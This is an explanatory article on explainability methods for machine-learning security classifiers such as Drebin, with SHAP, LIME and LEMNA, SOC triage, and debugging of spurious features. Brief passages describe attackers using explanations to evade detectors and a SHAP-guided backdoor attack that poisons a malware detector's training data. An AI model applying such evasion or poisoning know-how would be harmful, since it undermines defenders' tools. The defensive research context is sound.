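# Explanations of machine-learning security tools: debugging the model and helping the human analyst

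## Security classifiers and the explanations attached to them

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a file, a network flow, a log event or a piece of code as risky or not. Developers train it on examples whose labels they already know, then run it on items that nobody has examined. These models are used in malware scanners, in systems that detect network intrusions and in tools that search source code for vulnerabilities. They are needed mainly because there are too many items for people to check by hand. Google reported in February 2026 that Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android, scans over 350 billion apps a day, and that in 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store.

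A classifier returns a label, perhaps with a score. An explanation is an additional output that shows which parts of the input produced the label. The developer can use it to check the model (internal use), and the analyst handling a flagged item can use it to understand that item (external use).

### One app, from file to verdict

Drebin, an Android malware detector, is simple enough to follow by hand. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues tested it in *Drebin* (2014) on apps from 2010 to 2012, so its detection rates are out of date, but later classifiers process files in much the same way to reach a verdict.

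Drebin starts with the real file, an Android package that holds compiled code and a manifest, where the app's maker declares what the app needs. Researchers call the set of real files the problem space. Drebin reads the manifest and the disassembled code once, without running the app, and collects eight kinds of strings: hardware the app asks for, permissions it requests, permissions it actually uses, names of its components, system messages that activate it, calls that Android restricts, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. For an app that secretly sends text messages to premium numbers, it might collect the permission SEND_SMS, the hardware entry android.hardware.telephony and the call sendTextMessage. These strings describe the app in the feature space.

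A model cannot do arithmetic on strings, so Arp and colleagues gave each of the roughly 545,000 different strings in their dataset a fixed position in a list. An app becomes a row of digits, with a one at the position of each string it contains and a zero everywhere else. This row, a point in the vector space, is the model's only input. The model is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per position during training. To classify an app, it adds up the weights of the strings that are present and labels the app malware if the sum exceeds a threshold.

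*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes security classifiers in general, including neural networks, with these three spaces. It also concludes that attribution methods cannot supply meaning that the features do not encode, because they only explore the model. Drebin's row of digits records that the code contains a call to sendTextMessage, but not which function contains the call, what has to happen before it runs, or which number receives the message. No explanation method can recover those facts from the digits. The row also omits any code that the app downloads after installation, because Drebin never runs the app.

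DAMD, a neural network for the same task, keeps the app's whole sequence of opcodes (the elementary instructions of the compiled program) and turns each opcode into a row of eight numbers. An explanation of DAMD can therefore show where in the code to look, but only by marking individual instructions.

### Local and global, intrinsic and post hoc

A local explanation covers the verdict on a single item, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all items. Drebin offers both, since the weights of the strings in a given app explain that app's score and the full list of weights describes the whole detector. For the user, Drebin selects the strings in the app with the largest weights and puts each into a template sentence, such as a statement that the app communicates with a certain host.

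This works because the model is only a sum. Its explanation is intrinsic, which means a person can read it off the model itself. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, counts linear models and decision trees among such white-box models, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) among the black boxes. A black box needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Whether a model is a white box depends on its features as well as its algorithm. Some of the surveyed studies had replaced the feature names with integers, which makes even a linear model unreadable.

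Post hoc methods can also work at both levels, global and local. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) applies one such method, SHAP, to a random forest that classifies apps by their permissions, both to rank the permissions overall and to justify single verdicts. He et al. concentrate on local post hoc explanations because these give clues about the particular file that someone has to deal with and work with existing classifiers.

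### Feature attribution

Most of these methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature by its contribution to one verdict. For example, Arp and colleagues averaged each feature's contribution over the members of FakeInstaller, a malware family that hid in repackaged copies of popular apps and sent costly text messages to services its authors owned. These five features had the highest averages.

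| Feature | What it records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| sendSMS | a call common in malware | 1.12 |
| SEND_SMS | permission to send text messages | 0.84 |
| android.hardware.telephony | use of the phone hardware | 0.57 |
| sendTextMessage | a call that Android restricts | 0.52 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | permission to read the phone's status | 0.50 |

An app with exactly these five features and weights would score 3.55. The sendSMS feature contributes 1.12 of that, a little under a third, and this share is its attribution. Four of the five rows are traces of a single behaviour, sending text messages, but the reader has to notice this unaided.

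When the score is a plain sum, two ways of measuring a feature's contribution agree. Deleting sendSMS lowers the score by 1.12, and the slope of the score with respect to that entry is also 1.12. In a neural network the two measurements can differ. The network might react to the permission and the call only when both are present. Deleting either one then removes the whole effect, so some rule has to divide the credit between them. Attribution methods differ in that rule, and they form two families, one based on slopes and the other on deletions.

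Gradient-based methods measure the slope of the classifier's score, meaning how much the score would move if each input number changed slightly. They run the input forward through the network and then pass a signal back through its layers. This takes only one pass in each direction, but it requires access to the network's internals. The slope can also mislead, because once a strong feature has pushed the score to its maximum, the slope for that feature is zero even though it may have decided the verdict. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, starts from a reference input called a baseline, moves to the real input in small steps and adds up the slopes along the way. More steps require more computation. The result also depends on the baseline, and He and colleagues warn that choosing one takes knowledge of the domain. An all-zero baseline is an obvious choice for Drebin's features,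 but it represents an app with no permissions, no components and no notable code, which is not typical of harmless apps.

Perturbation-based methods need only the model's outputs. They alter the input, run the model again and compare the scores. LIME makes many altered copies of one item, fits a simple linear model to their scores, and presents that model's weights as the explanation, which is valid only for inputs close to that item. LEMNA adapts LIME to security data, where features often depend on neighbouring features. Shapley values come from game theory. They treat features as players who join a team one after another, and each player's value is its average effect on the score over every order in which the players could join. The number of possible teams doubles with each added feature. For a PDF malware classifier with 135 features, which is small for the field, the number has 41 digits.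 In practice researchers use SHAP, a framework with faster ways of computing or estimating these values. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted attribution method.

Removing a feature is hard because the model needs a value in every position, so the removed value must be replaced, and because security features depend on one another. For example, Android automatically adds the telephony entry to the manifest when an app requests permission to use text messages. Switching off the telephony entry while keeping the permission makes the model score an app that Android would not produce.

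Mohseni and colleagues find the same problem throughout Windows malware detection, where the headers, strings, imports and byte statistics all come from one file and vary together. Replacing a removed feature's value with one from another file creates combinations that no real program would have. Using a value that fits the rest of the file avoids this, but can assign importance to a feature the model never uses because that feature predicts one the model does use. The scores are correct for the chosen replacement rules, but different rules give different scores for the same model and file.

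### What happens to a flagged item

In a company, the item usually goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems. John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, summarises the SOC's work in five steps: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats. Classifiers are one source of alerts among several. For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, of whom 14 had used or designed machine-learning tools and 10 combined them with hand-written rules. One said that rules accounted for over 90% of detection. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

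Triage is the quick first look at an alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that raised no alert. Crowley notes that some organisations hire an outside firm to do triage and have their own staff handle the escalated cases. The simulated alerts in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) illustrate the information an analyst works from. Each had a timestamp, source and destination addresses, related events, a risk score for the machine and a reference to a public catalogue of attack techniques. Participants used this information to classify each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly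 or a false positive.

Analysts have little time for each alert, so an explanation attached to one has to be useful within minutes. According to SANS's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. Very little of that time would go to attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than true detections. Arp and colleagues considered a false-positive rate of 1% acceptable for a phone with some 40 apps, but the same rate over 350 billion daily scans would mean about 3.5 billion false alarms a day. Overloaded analysts start to suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity,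 and attackers can exploit the gaps.

Investigation is slower. For a suspicious program, it can mean reverse engineering, in which an analyst works out what the program does from the executable file alone. The analyst can read the code without running it (static analysis) or watch it run (dynamic analysis). Votipka and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, observed 16 reverse engineers and identified three phases in their work: an overview of the program, a scan of its parts, and focused experiments. The engineers mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the last.

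How long this takes for real malware is not well established. He and colleagues give roughly 92 minutes per sample, but that figure comes from *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022), which timed 72 people on two small exercise programs, of 146 and 207 lines, neither of them malware. The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average for both programs together, and the 39 novices took 340. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, which counted anyone who took more than 172 minutes as a novice. Working analysts face larger and often disguised programs, but they also have decompilers and debuggers, which the study withheld, so 92 minutes could be too high or too low for a real sample.

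The more useful finding is that experts skipped more of the code than novices. The two programs contained 155 basic blocks (short runs of instructions with no branches), of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the 155, compared with 6 for the median novice. Part of the skill is knowing which code to skip, and an explanation that pointed to the right functions might help with that.

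### Developer, analyst and attacker

Nadeem and colleagues identify three groups who read explanations in security: model users, model designers and attackers. The users are typically analysts. Designers want to know whether the model relies on sensible features and why it gets some items wrong. Attackers use the same explanations to look for ways to evade the model, corrupt its training data or copy it, and may also tamper with the explanations.

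Drebin's explanation for another malware family, GoldDream, contains a line that an analyst, a developer and the malware's author would each read differently. The host name lebar.gicp.net makes the second-highest contribution to the score, at 0.93. An analyst sees a server to block. A developer may worry that the model has memorised an address that will soon be out of date. The malware's author sees an easy fix, since moving the server takes 0.93 off the score and leaves everything else working. Drebin also stores its model on the phone, in a file of about 280 kilobytes, so an attacker could in principle read the weights without an explanation.

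*FINER*, by He and colleagues, has a different list: the developer, the security expert and the designer of the attribution method. It leaves out attackers because it assumes harmless inputs and models. One person can fill more than one role, particularly in a security company. Nadeem and colleagues use a malware analyst as their example of both a model user and a model designer, and they found several studies that either merge the two roles or never specify whom the explanation is for.

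## Two purposes: checking a model and understanding an attack

Internal use of an explanation means using it to check, debug or improve the classifier. External use means using it to understand the flagged file or event and decide what to do about it. The reader's subsequent decision determines which use it was. The use is internal if they change the model, its features or its training data, and external if they block a server, dismiss an alert or patch a program, no matter how much they thought about the model before deciding.

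*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two uses of explanations. A developer uses them to check that a malware classifier does not rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with the attack. An analyst uses them to avoid trusting the model blindly.

Elsewhere, "internal" and "external" usually describe people. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), a report on a workshop of academics, policymakers and industry experts, counts model developers as internal stakeholders, and end users and regulators as external ones. An analyst at the company that built the classifier is hard to place. Sorting by use avoids this problem, because the same analyst can use an explanation externally, to triage an alert, and internally, to help find out why last month's false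 alarms happened.

### Five points of comparison

| | Internal use | External use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model rely on sensible evidence? | What is this item doing, and how should we respond? |
| Reader | The model developer, who knows machine learning and has the training data | The analyst, who knows attacks, or a programmer whose code the classifier flagged |
| Moment | During training and validation, and after errors come to light | After deployment, while the alert is open |
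| Unit | The model's own features, often over many items | Something the reader can inspect or act on, such as a function or an address |
| Success | The developer finds a fault, and fixing it makes the model better on new data | The reader reaches a better or faster decision about the item |

The external question has two parts. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) separates confirming that an alert is correct from remediation, which requires knowing how an intruder got in or moved through the network, so that defenders can block the way back. An explanation of the verdict can help with the first part but often not with the second, because a classifier given only a file has no information about how the file arrived.

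The readers differ in what they know, which affects how they interpret the same output. Nadeem and colleagues applied LIME to a detector of malicious network traffic and found that it gave very low weights to all features for almost every connection they examined. Someone new to LIME would expect this to mean that similar connections get the same label, but Nadeem and colleagues took it as a sign that LIME's explanations had low confidence. They also describe two vulnerability detectors that use the same technique for different purposes. Both highlight suspect code using the activations inside a neural network, but one shows programmers why the model considered their code vulnerable, while the other lets the model's designers check that it focuses on the right code.

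A developer can ask for an explanation of any item, but an analyst responding to alerts never sees explanations of missed attacks, because those raise no alert. Nadeem and colleagues examined one such miss, a malicious connection to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop sessions. Attackers often target that port, but in the training data mostly harmless machines used it, so the model treated it as a sign of harmless traffic. The system built by He and colleagues computes explanations only for items labelled risky. They suggest that explanations of normal items would be more useful for debugging.

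A developer can work with explanations expressed in raw features, since the fix may be to delete a column from the dataset, but an analyst needs explanations that refer to things outside the model. Ndichu and colleagues report that among the most persistent barriers to using explanations in a SOC are formats that do not map onto operational security concepts. They consider counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have reversed the verdict, particularly suitable for a SOC because they suggest what to investigate next.

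Success is harder to measure for external use because it depends on the analyst. Agreement with the model is not enough, because an explanation that persuades an analyst to accept a wrong verdict does harm. Ndichu and colleagues warn of both over-trust and under-trust. Internal use is easier to test because a developer can retrain the model and measure it again, but the test data must not share the original fault.

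### Three hard cases

In the first case, a model reaches a correct verdict by relying on a spurious feature. Nadeem and colleagues trained a large collection of decision trees on CTU-13, a public dataset of connection records that includes traffic from virtual machines infected with real malware. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless connections). SHAP showed that it relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the connection's start time. Only the destination port makes sense as evidence. The start time will never recur, and the operating system usually picks the source port arbitrarily. In this dataset, however, the infected machines used a small set of source ports, so those port numbers predicted the label.

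Suppose that this model flags a connection from a machine that really is infected, mainly because of its start time and source port. The explanation gives the developer what they need, because it shows that the model relies on two features it should not use. When Nadeem and colleagues removed those features, the model's balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. A small decision tree trained on the same data fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They count both drops as improvements because the earlier figures would not have held on real traffic. The same explanation gives the analyst an accurate account of the model but no information about the attack. It could even mislead the analyst into taking the source port for a trace of the malware and writing a rule to block it.

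The second case is a false alarm, in which the same model gave a harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious. When Nadeem and colleagues moved the connection's start time back by four weeks and changed nothing else, the model classified it as harmless with a probability of 94%. This explanation shows a developer what the infected machine would also have shown, that the model has learned when the traffic was recorded.

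An analyst cannot safely dismiss an alert just because the verdict depends on the date of the traffic. In both cases, the explanation lists the start time and source port near the top, so the analyst cannot tell from it which connection is the real infection. An analyst who dismissed every alert with a bad reason would dismiss the infected machine along with the harmless one. A bad reason means that the verdict no longer supports the suspicion, but it does not show that the traffic is harmless, so the analyst still has to look at it. The developer does not have this problem because the test data are labeled.

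Some faults can be diagnosed only with the training data, which developers have but analysts seldom do. In another false alarm, a connection state coded as 54 contributed most to the prediction. Nadeem and colleagues judge that this would probably not be enough for an analyst to understand the mistake. They found the cause in the training data, where that value appeared almost exclusively in malicious connections.

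In the third case, an analyst has to judge the model in order to dismiss an alert. Prasse and colleagues (2021) regard this as the main obstacle to deploying machine learning against malware, because analysts need to be able to confirm or overturn a decision to block software. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a SOC, found the same need. Asked what it would take to trust the assistant more, one analyst wanted to see "how the Companion got to the conclusion". A developer might ask the same question, but the analyst is deciding about an alert, so the use is external. It would become internal if the analyst reported a fault and someone retrained the system. Nadeem and colleagues describe a malware visualisation tool that aims at both outcomes for files the model is unsure about. If the explanation makes sense, the analyst gains confidence in the verdict, and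 if it does not, that can prompt work on the model.

External uses differ in how faithful an explanation must be. An explanation that misrepresents the model could still help an analyst find the malicious function in a large program, provided it points to the right function. But an analyst deciding whether to overrule the model needs an accurate account of what the model relied on, so faithfulness matters as much there as in debugging. An explanation that is easy to read but unfaithful could do harm in that case.

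### Which use has research favoured?

He et al. argue that researchers applying feature attribution to security have paid much attention to internal uses such as model debugging. They say the few external uses involve pattern-based classifiers, whose features experts chose in advance. They cite two papers for the claim about internal uses, but neither is about debugging a detector.

One comes from *TagVet* (Pirch, Warnecke and colleagues, 2021), which examines the short tags, such as family names, that security companies attach to malware samples to organise large collections. Automatic tools assign most tags, and a wrong one can mislead an analyst. Pirch and colleagues recorded the system calls of 5,217 Windows malware samples as they ran, trained a neural network to predict the tags from the calls, and traced its predictions back to particular calls. For the tag "creates process with hidden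 window", the strongest signal was an argument called create_suspended, which programs typically use when they start a process in the background, so this tag fits the behaviour. The network stands in for whatever process assigned the tags, and was trained in order to be explained. Correcting the tags and later training a classifier on them is close to internal use, while an analyst who consults the result to decide how far to believe a tag is using it externally. Later in the same paper, He and colleagues list this work among explanations for "other security purposes".

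In the other cited paper, Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose features for a backdoor attack, in which an attacker corrupts a malware detector's training data to plant a hidden trigger. According to Nadeem and colleagues, the attack was up to three times as successful with SHAP as with a simpler way of choosing features. The attacker wants to damage the model, so the work fits neither purpose.

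The second half of the claim is too strong if it covers explanations in general. Nadeem and colleagues cite several detectors that highlight suspect lines of source code for programmers. He and colleagues compare their own method with DeepReflect, an earlier tool that points malware analysts to suspicious functions in compiled code. However, DeepReflect does not use feature attribution, and the claim may hold better if limited to methods that do.

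Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 studies, and their counts seem to directly contradict He and colleagues. Of these studies, 58% assist a model's users and 22.3% support its designers. The 22.3% includes work that tests the explanation methods themselves, so the share that checks classifiers is even smaller.

These percentages partly reflect the selection of papers, since Nadeem and colleagues looked at more than 300 and chose 75 to represent each problem area. Their user-assistance category is also wider than analysts' work on flagged items. It includes warnings to phone owners about malicious apps, browser warnings about phishing sites and methods for working out how a network protocol behaves. The intended reader was often unclear, as six studies treated user and designer as the same person and 17 named no reader at all. Nadeem and colleagues discuss 11 of those 17 under user assistance,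 so they assigned the audience themselves for some of the studies in the 58%. A more recent survey of graph-based malware detection, by Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, still combines the two uses, saying in one sentence that explanations help analysts to validate the model's output, understand attack vectors and design countermeasures.

### Counting by audience and counting by test

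The two positions differ less when we consider how researchers tested their explanations. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, with a median of eight participants. It is unclear what the 14% is a share of, because they refer once to the cases and once to the reviewed literature. If it is a share of all the studies, and every user study belonged to the user-assistance group, about three quarters of that group would still have had none. Because analysts' time is expensive, researchers usually measure fidelity and speed instead.

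In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) present their explanations as help for analysts, which is an external use, but test them by retraining classifiers, which is an internal one. They turn malware files into greyscale images, train neural networks to sort the images into families, and produce heatmaps of the regions that decided each verdict. They distinguish explanations that guide training from explanations that clarify a prediction, and place their own in the second group. They also propose that analysts compare a new sample's heatmap with a cumulative one for its family. To test the heatmaps, they blanked out the regions marked as less important and retrained classifiers on the masked images. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 2% to 8%.

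Counting by test would move many papers out of the external column, but not all of them into the internal one, so the reconciliation is only partial. A common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. A large fall is evidence that the explanation describes the model, but nobody has repaired a model or understood an attack as a result. The security literature most often names users as its readers, but the explanation itself is what it most often measures. He and colleagues are right that few studies show explanations helping human analysis, but that does not mean debugging received the attention instead. Neither they nor Nadeem and colleagues count how many papers went on to fix a model, so the evidence for internal use could also be thin.

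The best evidence that explanations are used more internally than externally comes from a study of practice that is now some years old. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled with debugging. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The most common readers were machine-learning engineers checking what a model had learned, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators.

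Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed cases. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. All eight organisations judged their explanations by mathematical criteria. For the three groups of experts, the criterion was completeness, which requires the attribution scores to add up to the model's output. An explanation can meet this criterion without improving anyone's decision about a loan.

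The interviewees also gave reasons for keeping explanations away from end users. Explanations often disagreed with expert judgement, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations. Some were too slow to compute while a user waited, and some risked revealing private training data. The first reason helps to explain why explanations served engineers more than end users, since a disagreement with experts is awkward to show a customer but valuable to an engineer. These findings are not specific to security, and the closest case was a classifier of malicious reviews. Most of the organisations in the second group also belonged to one non-profit partnership.

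### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Human tests of explanations are also rare outside security. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

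That figure is probably too low. The list of phrases covers experiments, tests, trials, evaluations, validation, feedback and interviews, but not studies, so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would be excluded before anyone read it. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed machine-learning papers and found that 11% had user studies and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. It left out venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The estimates differ mainly because the reviews searched different sources in different ways, but in all of them at least four in five papers had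 no test with users.

Existing tests are often weak. Among the 128 papers, 13 did not report the number of participants, many used college students, and some had only two or three domain experts. In some studies, participants only had to say whether they found the output explainable.

In *Position: The Explainability Paradox*, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) knew of only one study in which an expert had evaluated explanations for malware detection. That study, by Bhusal and colleagues, had a single participant. Li and Gadyatskaya overlooked a study by He and colleagues, who had asked five experienced malware analysts to choose between explanations and rate them. Five is still very few, and the analysts' preferences do not show that the explanations helped them work faster or make fewer mistakes.

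More recent work on alert handling comes closer to testing external use directly. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* compared written rationales, displays of the model's confidence, counterfactuals and combinations of these in a controlled study with security practitioners. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* followed analysts as they worked through their ordinary tickets, but it examined a whole assistant, so any benefit could have come from the work the assistant did rather than from its explanations.

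## Explanations for finding faults in a model

Most debugging with explanations is a search for spurious features. Accuracy alone rarely exposes them, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same quirks. Researchers have used many explanation methods for this search, but the full procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Collect the model's errors, along with the correct verdicts it was most confident about. The successes matter because a shortcut mostly produces correct answers on data that share the quirk.
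2. Compute an attribution for each of these items.
3. Look for features that score highly but have no plausible link to an attack, and check how often their values occur in each class of the training data.
4. Remove those features, or balance them by adding data in which they occur equally often in both classes.
5. Retrain the model and compute the attributions again, since it may have found a substitute.
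6. Compare the old and new models on data from a different source.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a detector of malicious connections on traffic from a test laboratory. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The test set contains 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless connections, and the detector gets 98% of each right, so it misses 60 attacks and raises 60 false alarms. The malware ran on virtual machines, while the harmless traffic came from office computers. The laboratory's virtual network adds a header to every packet, which leaves room for only 1,450 bytes instead of the usual 1,500. The detector uses the size of the largest packet in the connection as one of its features.

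The developer computes attributions for the 120 errors and for 200 confident successes. The size of the largest packet accounts for 62% of the total attribution, and the destination port comes second with 14%. A packet of 1,450 bytes is not a sign of malware, so the developer counts how often this value occurs. It appears in 96% of the malicious connections and 2% of the harmless ones. Most of the errors fit this pattern. Of the 60 false alarms, 54 have a largest packet of 1,450 bytes because they come from employees using a VPN (an encrypted tunnel to the office), which also adds a header. Of the 60 missed attacks, in 51 the largest packet is a different size.

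Deleting the feature might not be enough, because the average packet size also reflects the limit. The developer therefore records harmless traffic inside the virtual network until 1,450 is equally common in both classes, retrains the detector, and tests the original and retrained versions on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless connections from another company.

| Detector | Accuracy in the laboratory | Attacks detected elsewhere | False alarms elsewhere | Accuracy elsewhere |
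|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 310 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Retrained | 89% | 820 | 90 | 86.5% |

Judged on the laboratory data alone, the repair seems to make the detector worse. It also has a real drawback, because the retrained detector raises false alarms on 9% of the other company's harmless traffic instead of 2%.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argue in *LEMNA* that two assumptions behind LIME's single linear model often fail in security. The first is that the classifier's decision boundary is almost straight near the item being explained. If the boundary bends sharply, many of LIME's altered copies of the item land where the linear model no longer fits. The second is that features are independent, but a byte of machine code means little without the bytes next to it.

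LEMNA starts in the same way as LIME. It makes 500 copies of the item with randomly chosen features blanked out and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits several linear models together, in what statisticians call a mixture regression:

y = Σₖ πₖ(βₖ·x + εₖ)

Here x is an altered copy and y is the classifier's output for it. For the k-th linear model, βₖ is the list of coefficients, one per feature, πₖ is the model's weight in the mixture, and εₖ is its error. Guo and colleagues used six linear models, which together can follow a bent boundary that a single one cannot. To explain the output for an item, LEMNA takes the linear model that fits best around that item and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

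A penalty called the fused lasso deals with the dependence between features. If one linear model has the coefficients b₁ to bₘ, the penalty requires that

|b₂ − b₁| + |b₃ − b₂| + … + |bₘ − bₘ₋₁| ≤ S

A small S forces neighbouring features to have nearly equal coefficients, so they enter the explanation as a group. In Guo and colleagues' example of a negative product review, the explanation becomes the phrase "not worth the price" instead of the single word "not".

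No formula gives the best mixture directly, so LEMNA starts with a guess at the parameters. It then assigns each altered copy to one of the linear models, refits those models under the penalty, and repeats these two steps until the result stops changing. One explanation takes about ten seconds.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two systems. The first is a recurrent neural network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program, an early step in reverse engineering. It reads up to 200 bytes at a time, and they trained four versions, one for each level of compiler optimisation, on 2,200 programs. The second is a classifier of malicious PDF files with 135 features, built from about 10,000 files. They set S to 0.0001 for the bytes and to 10,000 for the PDF features, which depend less on one another. The larger value in practice switches the penalty off, so only the experiments on the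 function detector test the penalty. LEMNA approximated the real outputs of both systems much more closely than LIME did, with a typical error of 0.010 to 0.026, compared with 0.118 to 0.178 for LIME.

Guo and colleagues then used the explanations for three debugging tasks. The first was validation, checking whether the network's correct verdicts rested on patterns that reverse engineers know. In programs compiled without optimisation, 95% of functions open with the bytes 55 89 e5, which set up the function's working memory. LEMNA highlighted this opening. It also highlighted patterns that nobody had written down as rules, such as the opening of a start-up function that the linker adds to programs. Guo and colleagues grouped identical explanations and picked representative ones to discuss, so the cases show that the network had learned some sensible patterns but not how often it relied on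 them.

Explanations can help troubleshoot a model by showing which bytes led to an error. In one case, the network missed the start of a function because of two bytes, 50 fd, from a jump instruction that almost always appears in the middle of functions. Here, the jump was the last instruction before a new function. In another case, a return instruction caused a false alarm. It normally ends a function, but the compiler had placed it in the middle of one to make the program faster.

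To patch five models, researchers copied each misclassified input, replaced the five features that had most misled the model with random values, and added between 2 and 15 such copies to the training data. This was meant to weaken the misleading pattern so that the model could learn the real one. After retraining, the five models' combined errors fell from 486 to 242.

This result is less convincing than it looks. Guo and colleagues counted errors on the testing set and do not describe a further set of unseen files. If the copies came from those same errors, the models were in effect trained on test data. Nadeem and colleagues raise this concern about another study, which used knowledge of its test set to correct an intrusion detector. The LEMNA experiment also did not compare its copies with ones in which randomly chosen features were scrambled, so it is unclear how much of the improvement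 came from the explanations rather than the extra training data.

### Faults in datasets and labels

Sometimes an explanation is most useful for what it reveals about the data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that labels snippets of source code as vulnerable or not. They noted that the buffers (fixed-size areas of memory) in its dataset vary in size, and that a model could use the size to guess the label. That would be a spurious correlation, because code becomes vulnerable when it writes more into a buffer than fits, whatever the buffer's size.

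Researchers retrained the neural network of VulDeePecker, a vulnerability detector, and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers until every word or symbol of the code has a share of it. From these shares, they concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of artefacts in the dataset. They also argued, without relying on attribution, that correct answers on some snippets cannot come from understanding the flaw, because VulDeePecker's preprocessing makes it impossible to decide whether those snippets are vulnerable.

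The fault can also lie in the label. Pirch and colleagues, whose network predicts malware tags from recorded system calls, found this in the AutoIt malware family. They took the ten most relevant tokens in each sample, traced each to its system call, and counted which calls recurred across the family. One of these calls opened a window named "autoit v3". AutoIt is a scripting language, so the tag probably records which language the malware's authors used and gives little information about what the program does. The family's 136 samples also fell into 15 of the groups that Pirch and colleagues had formed by behaviour. Someone would have to decide what the tag is supposed to mean, because retraining the network without the window name would not solve the problem.

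### Trustee and the network classifiers

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain one verdict at a time. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) consider these methods unsuitable for debugging, because a developer's impression of the model depends on which verdicts they examine. Their tool, Trustee, approximates the whole classifier with a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

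Trustee runs the classifier on its training data and records the predictions. It trains a decision tree to reproduce them on a random sample. It then finds items on which the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the sample with the classifier's predictions, and trains another tree. After perhaps 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that matches the classifier best and prunes it to the branches that cover the most items. It repeats this process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. Pruning matters because the full trees can be huge, with 899 nodes for one classifier.

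Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data they could obtain. One was a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic, with a reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. It takes 784 bytes of each session as input, but the tree needed only three of them, bytes 43, 47 and 49, to reproduce every verdict on the test data. All the ordinary recordings included Ethernet headers, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was usually a protocol number in the VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in the others. So the neural network had learned a difference in how people had recorded the files.

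In a follow-up test, Jacobs and colleagues overwrote the three bytes in the VPN sessions with values typical of other traffic. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified every VPN session, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398, about as good as a coin flip, only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The tree had matched the network perfectly on the test data but was still an incomplete account of it. The network had learned other shortcuts as well, so a developer who removed only the three bytes would not have fixed the problem.

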